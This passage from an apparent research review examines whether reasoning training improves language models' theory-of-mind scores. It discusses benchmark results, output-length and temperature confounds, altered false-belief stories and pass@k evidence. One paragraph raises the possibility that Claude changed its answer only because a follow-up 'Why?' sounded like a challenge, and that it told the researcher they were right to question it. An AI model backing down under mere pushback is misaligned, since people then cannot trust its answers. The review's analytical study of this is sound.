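| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
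| Qwen3-8B, thinking off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Some of these gaps are tiny. GPT-4o's half-point lead over o3 on ToMATO is within sampling error, even if Gong and colleagues used all of the benchmark's roughly 5,400 questions. The gaps on HiToM are much larger, but the reasoning model did better in some pairings and worse in others.

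On ToMBench, much of the benefit came from belief questions, about two thirds of which are standard false-belief stories. When each category is weighted by its number of questions, belief accounts for nearly three quarters of R1's lead over V3 and almost all of Qwen3-8B's gain from thinking. On non-literal communication, which includes sarcasm, white lies and faux pas, V3 scored slightly higher than R1 (81.4% against 79.4%). This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning helps models track who saw what but does little for social judgment. However, the gains of o3 and Qwen3-32B were spread more evenly across categories, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

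On ToMATO, Qwen3-8B's score on second-order beliefs fell from 59.5% without thinking to 49.3% with it, while its score on first-order beliefs barely changed (71.7% without, 71.9% with).

HiToM shows the sharpest effect of order:

| | 0th order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| o3 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
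| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100.0 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |

R1 scored eleven points higher than V3 on first-order questions but forty-one points lower on fourth-order ones. Any explanation of R1's low overall score has to account for that reversal, because a model that was simply bad at thinking about other minds should not have done better on the first-order questions.

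The label "non-reasoning" is also a problem on HiToM, because the models given that label apparently wrote out their reasoning on half of the questions. The benchmark has two versions of its prompt, one for an answer alone and one for step-by-step analysis. V3 scored 66.5% on the direct version and 72.3% on the step-by-step version, and its score in the main comparison, 69.4%, is exactly the average. Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off is also the average of its two results (52.5%, 64.7% and 58.6%). Compared with the direct prompt alone, thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's score by 15.5 points rather than 9.4. V3 still scores well above R1 either way.

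### Longer thinking and lower scores

Gong and colleagues' first explanation is that the reasoning models think for too long. When they sorted R1's HiToM answers by length, the errors formed a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and most of the long wrong answers were to higher-order questions. This is only a correlation. Hard questions produce both long answers and errors, so the length may not cause the errors.

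They therefore varied the amount of thinking directly, using the reasoning-effort setting on OpenAI's models. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on ToMATO and ToMBench.

With the open models, Gong and colleagues could stop the thinking after a chosen number of tokens by inserting the marker that ends the chain of thought. The model then had to answer with whatever it had worked out so far. A cap of 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM from 48.1% without a cap to 70.6%, well above its 55.8% with thinking off. (Elsewhere they give its best cap as 1,000 tokens.) Qwen3-32B did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on ToMATO. Its ToMATO score rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its score with thinking off.

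Since the step-by-step prompt also helped V3 and Qwen3-32B, Gong and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of reasoning is best and that models should adjust the amount to the question. They add that the thinking and non-thinking modes succeed on different questions. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for every question would give 60.8%, against 44.6% for thinking alone. But that figure assumes perfect choices, and some of the 88 answers that were right in only one mode were probably luck, since even small changes of wording can make a model switch answers.

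### Taking away the answer options

The other explanation is that the list of fifteen containers distracts reasoning models from the story. In the chains of thought that Gong and colleagues examined, these models often looked for a justification for each option instead of following the story from the beginning. When the researchers removed the options from HiToM and asked for the container's name, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

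The rise is striking because removing the options also removes the chance of a lucky guess. Gong and colleagues call the original behaviour a shortcut, in which the model matches the story to an option instead of deducing the answer. The examples they print fit this explanation, but the effect of options clearly varies between models. On HopToM, Claude did far better with options than without, while DeepSeek's model did somewhat worse.

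### Slow-to-Fast and Think-to-Match

Gong and colleagues turned each explanation into a procedure and tested it on open models.

Slow-to-Fast uses the word "wait" as a sign that the model is going back over its work. The program counts each "wait" in the chain of thought. When the model is about to write a third one, the program inserts a fixed sentence in its place, telling the model to choose an answer by intuition. These are the HiToM and ToMATO scores before and after:

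| Model | HiToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 → 55.7 | 64.8 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 → 68.2 | 71.4 → 72.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 70.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1 | 58.6 → 57.8 |

On ToMBench the procedure changed scores by half a point or less, except for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which lost almost three points. Qwen3-8B's gain on HiToM only brought it back to its score with thinking off, so counting "wait" helped much less than the plain cap of 1,500 tokens. The three distilled models learned to reason by imitating R1's output and had no RLVR of their own, so their results are evidence about a style of reasoning more than about RLVR.

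In Think-to-Match, the model first thinks without seeing the options. The program supplies them either when the model would otherwise stop thinking or when it reaches its third "wait", and the model then picks the option closest to its conclusion. This improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions have more reasonable answers than the options cover. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. The model concluded that the smile might be a signal to go to the park, but none of the four options mentioned going to the park. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that options can give the answer away, but that without them a grader has to judge many defensible replies.

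### Were the answers cut off?

Much of the HiToM result may instead be due to a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues set the maximum output to 2,048 tokens wherever it could be set. R1's wrong answers were most often 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. At 2,048 tokens, that would be 3.9 to 4.9 characters per token, a normal rate for English, so this is about how long answers would be if the limit cut them off. A model that runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning gives no answer and presumably gets no credit, even if its reasoning was leading to the right container.

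This is an inference. Gong and colleagues do not report how many answers were cut off, in the main text or in the appendices. But truncation would produce most of the effects they observed:

- Higher-order questions take more steps, so more answers would hit the limit. R1 could then beat V3 at first order and collapse at fourth.
- Higher effort would make o3 use up its allowance more often.
- A cap on thinking would help because it forces an answer in time. Qwen3-32B's best cap on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, which allows almost as much thinking as a 2,048-token limit. If its uncapped runs were subject to that limit, the main difference was that the capped model had to answer.
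- Removing fifteen options would leave the model with less to go through, so it would finish sooner.

Whether the limit covered the thinking depends on the interface, but for OpenAI's models it normally does. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, hidden reasoning counts towards the output limit, and a response can end before any visible text appears. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, about twelve times what Gong and colleagues allowed. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a post on the company's forum, a developer reports that reasoning used up exactly 2,048 tokens and no answer arrived.

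It is less clear whether the 2,048-token limit cut off R1's thinking. DeepSeek's documentation counts the chain of thought toward the limit, which is 32,000 tokens by default. An earlier version, which survives in Apidog's *Reasoning Model (deepseek-reasoner)*, applied the limit only to the final answer. If Gong and colleagues used R1 through DeepSeek's own service under the earlier rule, the 2,048-token setting would not have cut off its thinking. They also read wrong answers by hand and sorted the errors into five types, such as losing track of who had left the room. None of the five was an unfinished answer. Many of the errors were evidently real mistakes, but the share is unknown.

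The temperature setting may also have hurt the reasoning models. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Gong and colleagues used zero wherever they could. On the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the page for Qwen3-32B recommends 0.6 for thinking mode and warns against always picking the most likely token. A copy of the smaller model's instructions, AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, explains that doing so can cause endless repetition, and recommends an output length of 32,768 tokens for most queries. SiliconFlow, which hosts R1, gives similar advice about that model's temperature, though the setting has no effect on DeepSeek's own service. A model stuck in a loop writes a very long wrong answer, which would look like thinking too much.

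Rerunning HiToM with the recommended settings and counting the unfinished answers would probably settle this. Extended thinking roughly tripled the average score on HopToM's fourth-order questions, which is a reason to doubt that long thinking is generally harmful. But the models tested on HopToM are newer than those Gong and colleagues used, so overthinking could also be a real fault that later training reduced.

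### What the pairs can say about training

Even if every score were sound, most of these pairs would not isolate the effect of RLVR. The two Qwen3 pairs use the same weights in both modes, so they only compare thinking with not thinking. Nobody outside OpenAI knows all the ways in which o3 and o4-mini differ from GPT-4o.

V3 and R1 come closest to isolating the effect of RLVR because they share a base model. R1 did better on ToMBench, somewhat worse on ToMATO and much worse on HiToM. But R1's training went beyond checkable answers, so these differences can't be attributed to RLVR alone. Truncation could also most easily explain the largest difference, on HiToM. The 3.3-point gap on ToMATO is better evidence against transfer, because R1's errors there were less concentrated in very long answers. But that gap is small, and ToMATO's answer key is based on what one language model wrote.

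### Whether social questions are harder to check

Gong and colleagues argue that thinking fails on social questions because they are only weakly verifiable, so more thinking adds noise and may lead the model to abandon a good first intuition. In mathematics, more thinking adds evidence because the model can check its intermediate steps.

The results don't fit this argument, though it is plausible for a question like the one about Ethan and Liam. Nothing in the conversation proves that Ethan sees annoyance in Liam's concern, and a model could go back and forth over it for a long time. But long thinking did the most damage on HiToM, where every intermediate step can be checked. A program by He and colleagues works out each answer by recording who saw what and what each character believes about the others' beliefs, and a model could keep the same record. If a lack of checkable steps were the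 cause, the damage should have been greatest on ToMATO and ToMBench, where the answers are more a matter of judgment, but changing o3's effort had almost no effect on either.

HiToM's rules are looser than the program behind them. In the prompt, characters "tend to" lie and "tend to" trust people who left later, and a model could use thousands of tokens working out how strictly to apply that. This would be a problem with vague instructions, which can also occur in mathematics problems, so it is a weak defense of the account.

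Gong and colleagues also based the contrast with formal reasoning on other researchers' results, including DeepSeek's finding that R1 far outperforms V3 in mathematics and code. They did not test the nine models on those subjects under the same settings. Competition problems often take R1 many thousands of tokens, so a 2,048-token limit might well have made it look worse than V3 at mathematics too.

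## Altered false-belief stories and the robustness explanation

Gong and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models on three standard benchmarks. But De Haan and colleagues found that thinking helped Claude on false-belief stories altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. They think RLVR made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, and do not conclude that it taught the model anything new about other minds.

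### Ullman's alterations

The idea of altering the stories comes from Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman was responding to Michal Kosinski, who had reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks at about the level of nine-year-old children. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. Asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Asked where John thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 98%.

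Ullman changed each story in four small ways, so that the original answer no longer made sense. GPT-3.5 kept giving it:

| Story | Change | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
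| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

GPT-3.5 did better when the prompt for the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating", favouring popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported an error there too, apparently because a stray double space in his prompt made the model favour chocolate.

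Ullman argues that the eight failures matter even beside a long list of successes. He compares the model to a machine that answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. The machine's average is over 99%, yet it evidently has not learned to multiply. He also expected that publishing his examples would spoil the test, because later models could learn from them.

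### New stories for newer models

De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote a new story for each of the eight changes. They added the stories to a set of psychological tests from a 2023 study in which most language models did worse than children aged seven to ten. They tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with thinking mode on and off. A response scored 1 if both the answer and the reasoning were right, 0.5 if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer when asked to explain it, and 0 if the reasoning was wrong.

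The older tests were nearly too easy for the models. Every model had a perfect score on the Sally-Anne stories except Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67 on the second-order ones. In the Strange Stories test, the model has to explain why a character says or does something puzzling. The models lost marks only on sarcasm and double bluff. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls out of a cabinet and explodes everywhere. His father comes in and says how clean everything is. Claude with thinking on and Grok-3-mini both considered that he might be sarcastic, but decided that he had not yet noticed the mess. Turning thinking on made no overall difference to Claude's score on this test.

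Thinking made a small difference on the Imposing Memory test, which asks true-or-false questions about long stories. Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. Judging by the averages for each question type, about a third of the lost marks were on questions about remembering plain facts, which takes no theory of mind. The rest were on one group of questions about nested mental states, where R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini also lost marks.

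The altered stories produced a larger gap. Each has two questions, so the maximum per story is 2:

| Altered story | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with a misleading label | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Driver who cannot read a road sign | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Friend who warns about the label | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
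| Label written by the person who filled the box | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Flower moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower moved from on top of one thing to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about moving the flower | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

De Haan and colleagues report no scores for the eighth story, which asks about the person who moved the object.

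### Jake's shoe box

The label story shows the kind of mistake thinking seems to prevent. Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He can't see inside. He then looks at the box and reads "nike shoes". The question is what he believes is in it.

With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory of what he had put inside. When the researchers asked why, Claude reversed itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys in and knew the label was wrong because he had written it. Claude got half marks for this, and with thinking on it got full marks on both of the story's questions.

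De Haan and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that Claude could solve the problem all along but did not reliably find the solution. That is plausible, since nobody gave it any new information about Jake. But "Why?" can also sound like a challenge, and Claude began its second reply by telling the researcher that they were right to question the first. A model that tends to back down when challenged would also have changed its answer here. Asking "Why?" after correct answers and counting how often the model changed them would help separate the two explanations.

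The follow-up question also gave Claude a chance to recover when thinking was off. When thinking was on, the researchers graded its visible reasoning instead. Excluding the two flower stories, which almost every model failed, Claude without thinking got full marks on four of the ten remaining questions and half marks on the other six. With thinking, it got full marks on all ten. The benefit of thinking may therefore be larger than the difference between the totals of 10 and 7, although ten questions are very few.

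### Why the models failed two of the flower stories

In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the model has to predict where he will look for it. The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. With thinking on, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

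De Haan and colleagues suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But the wording may be partly to blame. Ullman's version said that John looks around the room, and the new one leaves that out. "Where will he look for it?" also suggests that Adu hasn't spotted the flower yet, so a careful person might well say the chest. Another question has a similar problem. After the story about the friend's warning, the model is given the statement that Jake is delighted to find the box and must say whether it is true. R1 worked out that Jake had no reason to be delighted, but decided that he must be because the text said so.

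Claude's full marks on the see-through shoe box story also count against the picturing explanation. That story explicitly states that you can see what is inside. In the flower stories, the model has to work out what Adu sees when he walks in, and models may skip this step.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on FANToM, found some evidence for that in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. In their procedure, thought-tracing, a language model goes through a story step by step, records what one character perceives, keeps four guesses about what that character is thinking, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the character's actions. When they removed the perception step, GPT-4o's score fell by 16.2 points on a set of Sally-Anne stories and 17.0 on FANToM. Removing the weighting lowered its score by 4.2 points on the Sally-Anne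 stories and did not lower it on FANToM.

### Seeing false beliefs everywhere

To support their case, de Haan and colleagues reprint the benchmark results from that paper. The most revealing ones come from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories like Sally and Anne's. In some of them, the person has a false belief about where an object is. In others, the person's belief is true. These are the percentages of correct answers, with scores on FANToM's strict "All" measure, which requires every answer in a set to be right:

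| Model | False belief | True belief | Average | FANToM "All" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted for a chain of thought | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 40.7 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 | 28.3 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 37.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 1.9 |
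| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| QwQ-32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 |

As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose, its accuracy became almost perfect on false-belief questions and much worse on true-belief ones, while its average stayed the same. If each wrong answer on a true-belief question treated the person as mistaken, then at low effort o3-mini attributed a false belief in 62.5% of the stories that had one and 34.5% of those that didn't. At high effort, the figures were 99.5% and 71.5%. The gap was 28 points at both levels, so the extra reasoning made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs but no better at distinguishing them from true ones.

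On a benchmark made up only of false-belief stories, this would have looked like a large improvement in theory of mind. It may also explain the error about Adu, whose belief is supposed to be true. One possible cause is that stories in which an object moves while someone is away nearly always end in a false belief, so a model that recognises this kind of story can guess the ending. Ullman had raised the same suspicion about GPT-3.5.

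RLVR is probably not the only cause of the bias. Asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought raised its score on false beliefs by 37.5 points and lowered its score on true ones by 22.5. Kim and colleagues prompted three other ordinary models in this way, and their scores changed in the same directions, though less evenly. Not all reasoning models have the bias. QwQ had a strong bias in the opposite direction, and o1's score on true beliefs rose with its reasoning effort.

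The link between more thinking and more errors varied by test. On ParaphrasedToMi, R1 went through an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought when it answered wrongly and 6.2 when it answered correctly. On MMToM-QA, a test about a person searching a house for an object, the averages were almost equal (6.8 and 6.5).

### Two readings of the same table

De Haan and colleagues conclude from these results that reasoning training generally helps with theory of mind. They point in particular to FANToM, where a model scores only if its answers are consistent. Kim and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that training in mathematics and programming does not generalise to social reasoning.

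Much of the disagreement depends on the second row, which gives GPT-4o's score with a prompted chain of thought. GPT-4o scored 11.1 on FANToM when it answered directly, far below o1-preview and R1, but it scored 40.7 with the chain of thought, higher than R1 and every setting of the finished o1. De Haan and colleagues leave the second row out of their version of the table, which makes the gap look like an effect of reasoning training. When the row is included, most of the gap looks like an effect of writing out the reasoning, which GPT-4o could do when asked.

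The remaining differences are too small to show much. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 to 58 question sets, so o1-preview's lead over the prompted GPT-4o probably amounts to two sets. Results elsewhere are also mixed. On MMToM-QA, o1 scored about 76%, above GPT-4o's 56.5%, but R1 scored 49%.

The best support for de Haan and colleagues in this paper is that GPT-4o, using thought-tracing followed by a chain of thought, scored 54.7 on FANToM, higher than any of the reasoning models. Thought-tracing doesn't supply answers, so GPT-4o must already have had much of the necessary ability and needed a procedure for using it. RLVR could plausibly teach a model to use such a procedure without being prompted. In the Imposing Memory test, for example, Claude began by listing what each character knew without being told to.

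De Haan and colleagues also use this idea to reinterpret Ullman's results. If strange wording can make a model miss an answer it is able to find, failing an altered story does not prove that the model lacks theory of mind. Ullman would probably reply that coping with such changes is part of having the ability, just as someone who can multiply only familiar numbers can't really multiply. By that standard, a training method that made a model reliable on altered stories would have added what was missing. The two sides could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether RLVR had elicited an existing ability or instilled a new one.

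### Pass@k and the limits of RLVR

The claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning rests on Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they sampled n answers to each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and averaged this expression over all the problems:

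$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers and one is right. For k = 1, the fraction is 9/10, so pass@1 is 0.1. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 126 of them miss the right one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. For k = 10, the draw includes all ten answers, so pass@10 is 1.

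Suppose the model answers each of two problems ten times and gets one answer right on each. After training, it gets eight right on one problem and none on the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, so it is more reliable overall, but its pass@10 has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because it can now solve only one of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. These are its scores on 821 competition-style mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

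| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, another version of the model trained by RLVR solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them itself. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems that it had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. By contrast, a model distilled from R1, which learned to imitate R1's reasoning, did better than its base at every k they tried.

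### Evidence that RLVR can add abilities

Researchers at NVIDIA disputed this in 2025 using prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. They argued that long enough training lets a model solve problems that its starting model fails even after many attempts. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe training a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A reference copy limits how far the model can drift during training, and they replaced it with a more recent copy whenever progress stalled.

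Its average on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, but the gain was in single attempts, so it doesn't show that the model gained a new ability. Part of the gain came from formatting, because the starting model often failed easy puzzles by putting its answer in the wrong kind of marker. The starting model had already learned to imitate R1, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include several of the NVIDIA researchers, tested the trained models with hundreds or thousands of attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL scored 96% with a single attempt and the starting model scored 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. An earlier ProRL model kept its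 lead on a few kinds of puzzle however many attempts both models had. So prolonged training can apparently extend what a model is able to solve, but the second ProRL model lost more questions than it gained.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found better evidence for new abilities. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace one string of letters with another, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then used RLVR on puzzles whose step-by-step solutions would not fit in the space allowed. Before RLVR, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved such puzzles within 16 attempts by merging several steps into one valid shortcut.

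They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model even applied one kind of shortcut that its training had never required. But the shortcuts were built from steps the models could already do. When the small model's earlier training had not included enough chains of those steps, RLVR did not reliably produce shortcuts.

Other results also suggest that what a model has learned before RLVR matters. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RLVR taught a model to solve chains of three to five mathematics problems only if SFT had already shown it chains of two. Without those examples the model did not improve, even though it could solve each problem separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), RLVR greatly improved separate mathematical skills but did not reliably improve the ability to combine them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize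 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had each model imitate a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability before reinforcement learning. This method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point.

Models fail to combine skills in SimpleToM, where they correctly answer that Mary can't see the mold but don't use this when they judge her. If the results from mathematics carry over, RLVR could help a model combine the two steps, most likely if its training data already included some examples of people doing so. That would be a new social ability in practice, even if every part of it came from the base model.

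### A test on theory of mind

Nobody in this dispute measured pass@k on theory of mind, and de Haan and colleagues leave that to future research. They had no access to Claude's base model, and suggest comparing R1 with its own base model.

The test would need different questions from those in most benchmarks. When a question has two options, random guessing will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Even with HiToM's fifteen containers, it would be right at least once in 64 attempts about 99% of the time. The base model would then appear able to answer almost every question, and RLVR could not appear to add anything. The models would have to write their own answers, and someone would have to check that at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning about what the character knew. The stories would also have to include plenty of true beliefs, or a model could pass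 by assuming that every character is mistaken.

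## Training on mathematics alone and testing on other tasks

Several groups have looked for transfer more directly by training a model only on mathematics and then testing it on other tasks. They agree that reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with code, but disagree about whether it helps with less structured tasks. Almost none of them tested social reasoning.

### Mathematics-only training of Qwen3-14B

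Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. They divided the eight into "other reasoning", such as code and science questions, and "non-reasoning", such as following precise instructions. They concluded that most models' gains in mathematics did not transfer to other domains.

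Their measure of this is the transferability index. For each benchmark, they divide the model's gain by its score before training. They average these relative gains within a group of benchmarks, then divide by the average for mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}},\qquad G_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b=1}^{n_g}\left(\frac{v_b}{u_b}-1\right)$$

Here n_g is the number of benchmarks in group g, and u_b and v_b are the scores on benchmark b before and after training. If a model's scores rise by an average of 50% in mathematics and 10% in another group, its index for that group is 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

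The failures were mostly on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues list both indices for 15 models, of which 14 had a positive index for other reasoning tasks but 10 had a negative one for non-reasoning tasks. All nine models trained by SFT had a negative non-reasoning index, compared with one of the six trained by reinforcement learning.

Those models also differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems, and trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Two other copies learned by SFT from solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written, one with its thinking mode on and one with it off. Huan and colleagues kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. These are the scores:

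| Benchmark | Base | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
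| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

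The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all twelve benchmarks. Both SFT models got worse on every non-reasoning task.

The index makes the transfer look broader than it was. The reinforcement learning model scored 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for non-reasoning, but most of each figure comes from a single benchmark. The index for other reasoning falls to about 15 without ACPBench, and the non-reasoning index falls to about 5 without CoQA. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%, while IFEval's rise from 69.2 to 70.0 counts as about 1%. A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index, because that gain is the denominator. The SFT model without thinking improved least at mathematics and had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning.

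Some of the largest changes may reflect the format of the answers more than ability. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, which is lower than guessing would normally give, and all three kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 69%. On HaluEval, guessing should get about half the answers right, so scores of 2.3% and 3.3% suggest that the SFT models often answered in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The gains on GPQA and LiveCodeBench are better evidence of transfer, because the base model already answered a fair share of those questions correctly.

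### Changes in representations and word choice

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities because it changes the model less. To test this, they gave each model the same questions before and after training and recorded its internal activations at every layer. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and measured how far the average position had moved:

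| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning moved least in every group. But on non-reasoning tasks it moved almost as far as the SFT model with thinking, even though it scored 53.2 on average and the SFT model scored 21.1. Distance alone therefore can't explain why the SFT model lost abilities that the other model kept.

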